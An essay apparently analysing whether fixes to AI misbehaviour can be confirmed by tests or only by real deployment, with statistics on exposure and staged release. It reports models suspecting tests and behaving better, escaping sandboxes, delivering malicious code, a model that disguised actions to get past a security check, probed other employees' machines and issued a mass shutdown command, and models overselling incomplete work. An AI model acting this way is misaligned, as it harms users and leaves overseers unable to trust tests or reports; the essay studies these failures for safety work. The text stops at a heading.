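# Accepting real-world harm as the price of deployment evidence about AI fixes

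## Why tests may not show whether a fix worked

When an AI model misbehaves, for example by deleting a user's files, inventing a source or entering a computer without permission, its developer retrains it, rewrites its standing instructions or adds software that blocks certain actions. Developers do most of their checking of whether the change worked before release, using tests that they or outside bodies design. These tests can mislead, and some of what a developer needs to know appears only once people rely on the changed system for real work, when a failed fix can hurt them.

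Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested how the model behaves in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

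That looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems in general are losing several of the properties that let people track what they do and catch misbehaviour.

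### Some terms

A *fix* is a change to a model or its safeguards meant to stop an observed misbehaviour. If a coding assistant deletes files without asking, two possible fixes are retraining it and adding a rule to the surrounding software that holds every deletion until the user confirms it. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is a looser example, since the two models differ in many ways.

*Deployment evidence* is what a developer learns about a fix from the system's behaviour in real use rather than in tests. For the coding assistant, one example is the number of users who lose files in the month after the retraining. *Exposure* is the number of real uses in which the failure could occur while the fix is still unproven. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests that involve deleting something before anyone knows whether the retraining worked, the exposure is 10,000. At that scale, even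 a small failure rate produces many failures. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheat by passing a check without doing the task. The best model cheated 0.8% of the time. A failure rate of 0.8% over 10,000 uses is 80 failures.

Deployment can be external or internal. In *external deployment*, a model serves the public, as ChatGPT does. In *internal deployment*, a model does practical work for the company that built it, such as writing the company's code, whether or not the public can use the same model. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes a model a generation beyond Mythos 5.2 that already speeds up research inside Anthropic. Internal deployment has also led to incidents.

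*Evaluation awareness* is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. An early and much-discussed example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which told its testers "I think you're testing me". According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, Anthropic reported at the time that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after noticing it was being tested.

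Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model that guesses would rank the test transcript as more test-like half the time. The 12 models did so 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. The study did not try to measure whether models use this ability in the middle of a task and act differently as a result.

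### Two readings of a lower score

The fall from 39% to 3.1% has two obvious explanations, and both could be partly true. Mythos 5.2 may have become less inclined to reach outside a sandbox, or it may be about as inclined as before but hold back because it recognises the scenario as a test.

A little arithmetic shows why the score cannot settle it. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the scenarios as tests and behaves perfectly in those, and fails at a rate *r* in the rest. Its score is then (1 − *a*) × *r*. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the failure rate is close to *r*. So a score of 3.1% is compatible with very different models:

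| Share of scenarios recognised as tests (*a*) | Failure rate when the model suspects nothing (*r*) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |

When the model in the third row does not recognise a scenario as a test, it fails as often as Mythos 5 did, so nothing has improved. This is an extreme case, because the model would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests and behave perfectly in every one of them. Suspecting that a scenario is a test is much weaker than that.

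The 43% comes from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If 43% also held in the sandbox test, an unimproved Mythos 5 would still have failed in about 22% of scenarios, so most of the remaining drop would be real. Mythos 5.1 failed the sandbox test 21% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 3.3%, yet their awareness scores in the audit are nearly identical. This too is decent evidence of some true improvement, though it assumes that awareness in one set of scenarios tracks awareness in another. As cheema complains, Anthropic has given no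 estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

AISI found the same ambiguity in a different test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider uninvolved in the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and the Claude models released after it did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also raised the possibility of an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend) far more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers therefore conclude that they cannot confidently credit the drop to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to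 Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Research is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, so it is unclear how suspicious to be of a good test result. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert misbehaviour, as one would expect if the awareness had been suppressing it. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that the awareness models put into words has limited effect on what they do. The effect probably varies by model and by test, so these findings are of little help to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model.

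Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the model writes down its suspicions that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, two researchers at OpenAI, followed the company's o3 model through training. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log to avoid a penalty, a version from late in the training that builds capabilities misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about graders or oversight outside the scenario in 54.9%. In the released version, these rates fell to 0.7% and 2.7%. The two researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model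 so often voiced its awareness of being tested.

Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of runs it also stated that its tool results were fabricated.

### Narrow coverage and unrepresentative prompts

A test can mislead even when the model does not detect that it is being tested, partly because tests cover few of the situations a system will meet. All 100 of UK AISI's scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they offer no evidence on how far the findings extend to other work. Gray Swan's benchmark has 25 scenarios. Running each of them many times gives a more precise rate for those 25 but no information about other scenarios. AISI asked readers to interpret its earlier results on sabotage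 by Claude models cautiously, partly because its tests covered a limited range of misaligned behaviours.

Whether a fix appears to have worked can depend on the test. Mythos 5.1 attempted the attack in 0.3% of runs in AISI's challenges, which seems to show that the problem was fixed, but it still used outside credentials or files in 21% of scenarios in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. The choice of what to count matters too. Siren, an Anthropic test that also tempts models with something useful outside a weakened sandbox, measures whether a model reaches outside separately from what it does once there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models still left the sandbox in roughly 20% to 33% of scenarios, but misbehaved much more rarely once out than their predecessors did. Whether these results suggest that the problem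 was fixed depends on whether the concern is escape or misuse.

Coverage is a particular problem for fixes because, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya note, developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests and then work to improve the score on them. This process can remove the known version of a failure but leave closely related ones, and the test results would be the same as if it had removed them all.

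The other reason is that test prompts are often unlike the ones people write, even when they cover the right kind of situation. Ordinary office work rarely includes a problem that a model can solve only by breaking out, so the 39% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 broke rules for paying customers. Test conditions can also hide a failure. GPT-5.5 delivered malicious code in none of AISI's runs, but when it stopped short, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles and much less about harm or the limits of the task. It might deliver malicious code in a setting with fewer obstacles.

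Results can also depend on whether a test asks the model about an action or lets it act. AISI's researchers took Mythos 5 at the point where it was about to attack a software maintainer and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Given enough of this information and asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. Five of the six other models showed the same kind of gap between answers and actions, most less severely. A developer who checked a fix only by asking questions would have passed all of these models.

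These two weaknesses also make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. If a model can distinguish test transcripts from real ones nearly nine times in ten, the text of the two must differ. Each difference is a flaw in the test that also helps the model recognize it.

### What real use adds, and what it costs

Real use has these defects to a lesser degree. The prompts are real, they cover whatever people do with the system, and the model has less reason to suspect a test. In samples of live traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns with the public. If Mythos 5.2 keeps to its limits over many thousands of real tasks that tempt it to break them, it becomes hard to keep doubting that the fix worked. If it doesn't, the developer learns that the fix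 failed only after the failure has affected someone.

AISI used to leave internet access on during its cybersecurity tests because a model's real abilities are hard to judge in an artificial setting. In July 2026, this more realistic setup revealed behaviour in Mythos 5 that AISI had never seen so clearly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer routinely gives models internet access in these tests, and it did its follow-up work entirely in simulation. This protected the public but brought back the doubt about whether the models' good behaviour was only for the test.

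Simulated deployment, which imitates real use without letting the model's actions take effect, can narrow the gap, but a model may recognize the imitation too. Evidence from real use is also slow to arrive. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* (2026) reviewed that summer's incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that the people running the tests took at least several days to notice what their models had done, and in some cases weeks or months. Those people knew which model they were testing and what task it had been given. A company has a harder job when it must watch millions of ordinary conversations for the return of a failure it believes it has fixed, and the failures continue until it notices.

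## The argument for accepting some harm in order to learn

A developer who releases a changed model before anyone knows whether the change worked puts people at risk and needs to justify it. OpenAI's justification has for years been *iterative deployment*, which means releasing systems in steps and using what it learns from real use to improve the next step.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work a person can, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by practicing on today's weak systems, treating them with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point in that series. It concludes that the way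 to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Release also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI, but those reasons would apply even if developers learned nothing about their fixes.

OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, OpenAI says it would probably test the model in secure settings while it looked for ways to reduce the risk. It might then limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

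OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the point more strongly at a conference in November 2026, saying that confronting reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026).

OpenAI does not number its reasons, but they amount to roughly this:

1. No set of tests anticipates every way a system can fail.
2. Real use reveals failures that the tests missed.
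3. The harms that present systems cause are small, and developers can correct them.
4. What developers learn from present systems carries over to later, more capable ones.
5. No cheaper source gives the same evidence.

If all five are true, a developer who exposes nobody today spares people some small harms but leaves them to face larger ones later, from more capable systems that nobody has learned to make safe.

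### How well the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that tests are incomplete. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, yet could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. But some important kinds of failure are predictable. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had worked around its restrictions to finish its tasks. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi replied that none of this was really unexpected, since people worried about AI had predicted such behaviour for years. In OpenAI's defence, a developer can know that a failure is possible without knowing which model will show it or how often. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they hit a restriction, so testing them for escape attempts might have found little. Still, OpenAI could have run such a test on the more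 persistent model before giving it to employees.

The best evidence that real use reveals what tests miss comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks identified in research, such as misleading political content. It then stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the texts GPT-3 could write, because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study of longer texts showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

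However, real use reveals only the failures that someone notices and reports to people who can act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team at the company saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant those signs were. This happened during training, where OpenAI controlled the whole environment. A defender of iterative deployment can reply that the remedy is better monitoring, and that a developer who deploys nothing will not notice these failures either. That seems right, but it means the value of deployment evidence depends heavily on the *detection rate*, the share of actual failures that monitors, users or outsiders notice.

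The claim that present harms are small and correctable has a fair amount of historical support. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of misuse, but its eventual release did no obvious damage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off, which it cannot do once others have their own copies. For this reason thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks developers can responsibly take more risk with closed deployment than with open release. In a more recent example, a model got onto the internet from a supposedly closed training environment in September 2026. According to Doan, in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, it sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France, to an outside chatbot.

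The harm there was trivial, but the correction was slow. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run failed to stop automatically, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. A model that can act on its own can do a lot in two hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that autonomous action makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Developers can partly address this with automatic shut-offs and limits on what a model can reach. These measures keep the premise plausible for chatbots and closely supervised agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer), but it is becoming less plausible for the most capable agents. Altman seems to share some of this worry. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes him as saying it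 would be "very bad" if AI companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four.

The claim that lessons carry over to later systems is probably the weakest of the five. OpenAI supports it by arguing that progress is continuous, and that if each system resembles the one before, most of what developers learn about one should apply to the next. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts this fits OpenAI's releases. Trager thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. thezvi adds that greater capability may make safety methods stop working just as it makes failures more dangerous.

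OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this to some extent. Many of its controls approved or blocked one action at a time, but the persistent model described below could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together produced something nobody would have approved. OpenAI had to build new monitoring as a result. It can reply that general methods carry over even when particular safeguards do not, since a habit like turning incidents into tests does not depend on how long a model works. This is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the original premise. It gives a developer some confidence that it can find and fix the next model's failures, but very little that its current fixes will work on that model.

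Finally, the premise that this evidence cannot be gathered with less harm is too strong as stated. In June 2026, OpenAI itself published a method for simulating a deployment before release. According to AI Brief (2026), the method's aggregate predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5, with half of them further off than that, and it helped OpenAI catch one misbehaviour before launch. However, the study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from real deployments, so the method seems to complement real use more than replace it. A more defensible premise is that developers should turn to less harmful sources first and reserve real use for the questions those sources leave open.

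### Who has to prove what

Even if the premises were sound, they would not show how much evidence a developer needs before it goes ahead. OpenAI lists "embracing uncertainty" among its principles, meaning that it learns from deployment as well as from theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which treats the same uncertainty as a reason to wait. The response is part of a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

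The author argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) would kill everyone, companies should not build it until they know how to prevent that. Companies have no scientific duty to run an experiment that they expect to be fatal. They also have evidence without running it, because they can use theories based on past observations to make predictions. For example, the last 50,000 years of life on Earth suggest that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. The response compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco-industry advertisement that questioned the statistics on smoking and lung cancer, and with a 1997 Mobil advertisement on global warming.

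The author also thinks OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards, because a company that says it may cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. OpenAI instead relies on the hope that more capable AI will help align AI, though it admits this is "not yet proven".

The strength of this argument depends a lot on the kind of failure. If the worst a coding assistant can do is delete files that have backups, demanding proof of safety before every release would probably do users more harm than good. But nobody would be left to apply a lesson learned from extinction. The dispute also depends on whether anyone has to build the later systems. OpenAI compares learning on the way to more capable AI with getting there unprepared. MIRI's author wants companies to stop racing towards it, and lessons about how to make a system safe are worth much less if no one builds it.

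OpenAI answers this partly by pointing to competition. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is a serious practical difficulty for any company that waits alone, but it is an argument for common rules and does little to show that exposing people to harm is justified.

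Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, makes a narrower criticism. Brundage, the first author of the 2022 account of GPT-3's misuse, does not oppose iterative deployment but disputes how OpenAI now describes its caution with GPT-2. In 2019 the company first gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration, then released a partial version, and months later released the full model. OpenAI's 2025 statement attributes the initial caution to its old belief in a sudden jump to AGI. According to Nolan, Brundage replied that none of the caution rested on that belief, and that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends.

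Brundage worries that retelling GPT-2's release as a case of mistaken caution shifts the burden of proof. People who raise concerns must then produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. The concern seems well founded, since the release's harmless outcome does not show that the caution was foolish. OpenAI did not know the outcome in advance, and it released the model slowly to find out while it could still stop. thezvi makes a similar point, and adds that iterative deployment is good only if the developer uses it partly to decide when to stop.

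OpenAI has since accepted some of the burden of proof. According to Free Press Journal's summary, its November 2026 essay proposes that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive level of capability. Altman has said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it outside research, and another before its public release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. This approach is more cautious than "just keep shipping", but it is still far from MIRI's position because OpenAI itself judges when the evidence is good enough.

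### The model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI's main recent example of the method is an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed its staff limited use of the model under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model then misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

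Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way past them. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published the results. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

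In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, it got past the check by disguising what it was doing. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the check.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which the company says the model had been bad at. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can pause a session and alert the user. It gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

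OpenAI checked the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards when it published its account several weeks later.

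### How much the case proves

In this case, OpenAI's tests had missed something important, and the company responded by taking a valued model away from its own researchers. thezvi praises OpenAI for both the pause and the candour. Limited access probably helped too, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model.

It is less clear that real use was necessary to find the problem. OpenAI says the behaviour appeared during internal use, but the benchmark case happened in an internal evaluation, and the private solutions in the other case were on an evaluation's systems. Longer and more varied tests might have revealed both kinds of behaviour before employees had access. OpenAI's account is therefore better evidence that its old tests were inadequate than that only deployment could expose the problem.

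The case is weak evidence that the fix worked. OpenAI does not report how many situations it replayed, how many times the model misbehaved in them, or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. The company already knew what had gone wrong in every situation it replayed, so the replay could not show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, because its behaviour varies from run to run and the reconstruction is imperfect.

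The low-severity examples are not entirely reassuring either. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The command could have done real damage, so this incident's low severity score partly reflects luck.

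The weeks after access resumed could in principle be better evidence, because the tasks were real and OpenAI did not choose them to check the fix. But OpenAI did not publish a count of uses. With limited access, several weeks could mean a few dozen long sessions or many thousands, and the absence of a serious failure means very little if there were a few dozen and quite a lot if there were thousands. OpenAI was also still adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so for some of that time the fix in use was slightly different from the final one. And "no serious circumvention" covers only what the company noticed, so the report would have been the same if a model had got past the monitor without leaving an obvious trace.

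The replay measured how much misbehaviour the safeguards caught, but thezvi had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted any. If the improvement comes mostly from the monitor, the model may be as inclined to break its restrictions as before, and the fix will work only where the monitor is on and only until a model learns to avoid it. A day after publishing its account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which it had deliberately left the new safeguards off. OpenAI also trained the model, and says that improving on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Because it changed the model and the safeguards together and published no separate results, outsiders cannot tell how much the training contributed.

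*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, makes a different criticism of the decision to restore access. OpenAI had never published the standard that the model had to meet, so even if it followed its review process perfectly, outsiders would learn nothing about whether the safeguards were adequate. The author searched the developers' safety policies and related research for a rule on resuming after a pause. They contained numbers for how capable a model must be before a developer has to act, but almost none for what must be true before the developer can resume. The closest proposal sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, but leaves open what counts as adequate. A useful standard for the July model would have stated, before any employee regained access, how many sessions OpenAI meant to observe and how many failures would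 make it pause again.

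## How much exposure it takes to learn whether a fix worked

The number of uses a developer should watch before trusting a fix depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be. Suppose a changed model fails in a share *p* of the uses in which the failure could occur, and each use is independent of the rest. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. A developer that sees no failures in *n* uses can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result very unlikely. Statisticians usually take "very unlikely" to mean a probability below 5%, and e⁻ᵖⁿ falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

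Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. They use it when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect, because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, the drug may still cause it. If none of 3,000 patients has a stroke, the trial rules out a stroke rate above 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 1 in 5,000 remains quite possible.

### Exposing a bad fix and confirming a good one

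Suppose a coding assistant deletes files without permission in 30 of every 100,000 requests that involve deleting something, and its developer wants a fix to bring the rate below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that the fix meets this target takes 300,000 uses without a failure. If the fix did nothing, those 300,000 uses would contain about 90 failures, but the developer would probably see one much sooner. The first 10,000 uses would contain three failures on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A single failure in the first 10,000 uses is strong but not conclusive evidence against the fix, because a fix that only just met the target would also fail at least once in that many uses about 10% of the time.

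Confirming that a fix works takes at least 300,000 uses, and even a good fix may fail during them. If the true failure rate is half the target, the chance of seeing no failures in 300,000 uses is only 22%. If it is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. After one failure, the developer can still make the same claim if there is no second failure in about 474,000 uses in total. A working fix does little harm during this period because it rarely fails. But the developer doesn't yet know that the fix works, so everyone who uses the system in the meantime is taking a risk of unknown size.

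The time this takes depends on traffic. A system that handles a million relevant uses an hour reaches 300,000 in 18 minutes. A model with 300 trusted users, each running ten relevant sessions a week, takes almost two years to reach the same number, by which time its developer will probably have replaced it. High traffic also makes a given failure rate less reassuring, because at a million uses an hour, a rate of 1 in 100,000 still means 240 failures a day.

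### Failures that nobody notices

These figures assume that the developer learns of every failure. If it learns of only a share *d*, a clean record limits only the rate of *noticed* failures, and the upper bound on the true rate rises to 3/(*dn*). With a detection rate of 0.1, 300,000 uses with no noticed failures rule out only rates above 10 in 100,000, and the developer needs 3 million such uses to reach its target of 1 in 100,000. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, when investigators report seeing no side effects, how thoroughly they looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

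A detection rate of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, analysts checking whether a drug causes a side effect may multiply the number of known cases by up to 10 to account for unreported ones.

With AI systems, the detection rate depends a lot on the type of failure. Users will usually notice that their files are missing, but they may not notice that a model has cheated on a long task. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research describes giving long, hard tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often oversold incomplete work, and their write-ups sometimes persuaded a second AI that was reviewing it. Reviewers were much more likely to catch cheating when Greenblatt told them which kind to look for. This makes a fix harder to check, because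 it may replace a known kind of cheating with an unfamiliar one. The detection rate may be close to zero for covert underperformance, where a model quietly does worse work than it could.

A developer can estimate its detection rate if it has two independent ways of detecting failures. If its monitors flag 40 failures, users report 30, and 12 are on both lists, then the monitors caught 40% of the failures that users reported. This suggests that the monitors catch about 40% of all failures, so the total is near 100. The two lists together contain 58 different failures, so the combined detection rate is about 0.58. This estimate will be too high if conspicuous failures tend to end up on both lists, as they probably do.

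### What a failed fix costs before rollback

The detection rate also affects how much harm a failed fix does. The following estimate is a simple calculation worked out here and does not come from the literature. If people notice each failure with probability *d*, then on average 1/*d* failures have happened by the time they notice the first. More happen while the developer confirms the problem and carries out a rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version. If *S* is the harm done by one failure, *f* the number of failures per hour and *h* the hours between the first noticed failure and the rollback, then

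expected harm ≈ *S* × (1/*d* + *f* × *h*)

In the coding assistant example, if the fix did nothing, a million relevant uses an hour lead to 300 failures an hour. With a detection rate of 0.1, someone notices a failure after ten of them on average, so this takes about two minutes. If the rollback comes 30 minutes later, another 150 failures will have happened, and the expected harm is 160*S*.

| Situation | Expected failures before rollback |
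| --- | --- |
| As above | 10 + 150 = 160 |
| People notice every failure | 1 + 150 = 151 |
| Rollback takes 3 minutes | 10 + 15 = 25 |
| Only 1% of traffic gets the fix | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 |
| Only 1% of traffic gets the fix, and people notice every failure | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

When a fix is released to full traffic, better detection barely helps, because almost all the harm happens after someone has noticed the problem. A faster rollback or a smaller release helps far more. Once the release is small, most of the remaining harm happens before anyone notices.

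The delay could be longer than half an hour. A two-hour delay, as in OpenAI's September 2026 sandbox incident, would bring the total here to 610 failures, and a three-day delay, as in that summer's other incidents, would bring it above 21,000.

The formula leaves out several things that would usually make the outcome worse. Few developers withdraw a release over a single report, and a developer that waits for five reports must expect 50 failures before it acts, rather than ten. Some failures do far more harm than others, so an average value of *S* can mislead. If the fix had no effect, rolling it back restores a version with the same fault, so the developer may have to switch the feature off instead.

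### Releasing in stages, with a rule for stopping

The table shows the basic argument for a *staged release*, in which a developer gives a changed system to a small share of users and widens access only if the results are good. Software companies routinely release updates in stages, but they don't always make wider access depend on the results. Apple's App Store, for example, lets developers use a phased release, which spreads an update over seven days on a fixed schedule.

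*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with one that sets the size of each stage from the estimated harm so far. Before release, the company sets a budget for the total harm it will accept and decides what small chance of exceeding it to tolerate, say 5%. It divides that chance among the stages, so ten equal stages get about 0.5% each. At every stage, it randomly assigns some users to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. It compares the two groups to estimate how much of the budget the release has used, then chooses the largest next group that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's share. The group can grow to half of all users, where the comparison is most informative. If no group is small enough to keep the risk within that share, the release stops.

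A simplified version for the coding assistant shows how quickly such a release can grow. Suppose the developer will accept 20 failures in all. At first it can't rule out that the fix did nothing, so it plans for a rate of 30 failures in 100,000 uses. At that rate, 40,000 uses would produce 12 failures on average, and more than 20 only about 1% of the time. If no failures occur, the rule of three gives a lower rate to plan for, so the developer can make the next stage larger at the same risk.

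| Stage | Rate the developer plans for | Uses in the stage | Ceiling on the rate if there are still no failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 in 100,000 | 40,000 | 7.5 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 7.5 in 100,000 | 160,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 800,000 | 0.3 in 100,000 |

After three stages with no failures, the developer has passed its target. But the table's figures hold only if the developer notices every failure. If it noticed only one in ten, a fix that did nothing would harm 12 people on average in the first stage, and there would be about a 30% chance that the developer noticed none of those failures. A first stage with no noticed failures would rule out only rates above 75 in 100,000, which is worse than the rate the developer started with, so it would have no grounds for widening access.

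Li, Mao and Bojinov simulated their full method 5,000 times for each of several kinds of data. The release went over budget in about 1.2% of runs, well under the 5% allowed. However, the method failed when the new version became steadily more harmful with each stage, because the method sets the size of each stage from the results of earlier ones. An AI system could easily become more harmful in this way, for instance if people trust it with riskier work as they get used to it. The method also assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on which version other users have, which is doubtful for agents that share files or act on the same websites.

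The three researchers also compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating individual users from group averages. LinkedIn's data scientists had set no explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the method produces when it saves part of the budget for later stages. This suggests that outsiders could sometimes infer how much harm a company was implicitly prepared to accept from how quickly it widened access.

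### Leaving time for harm to appear

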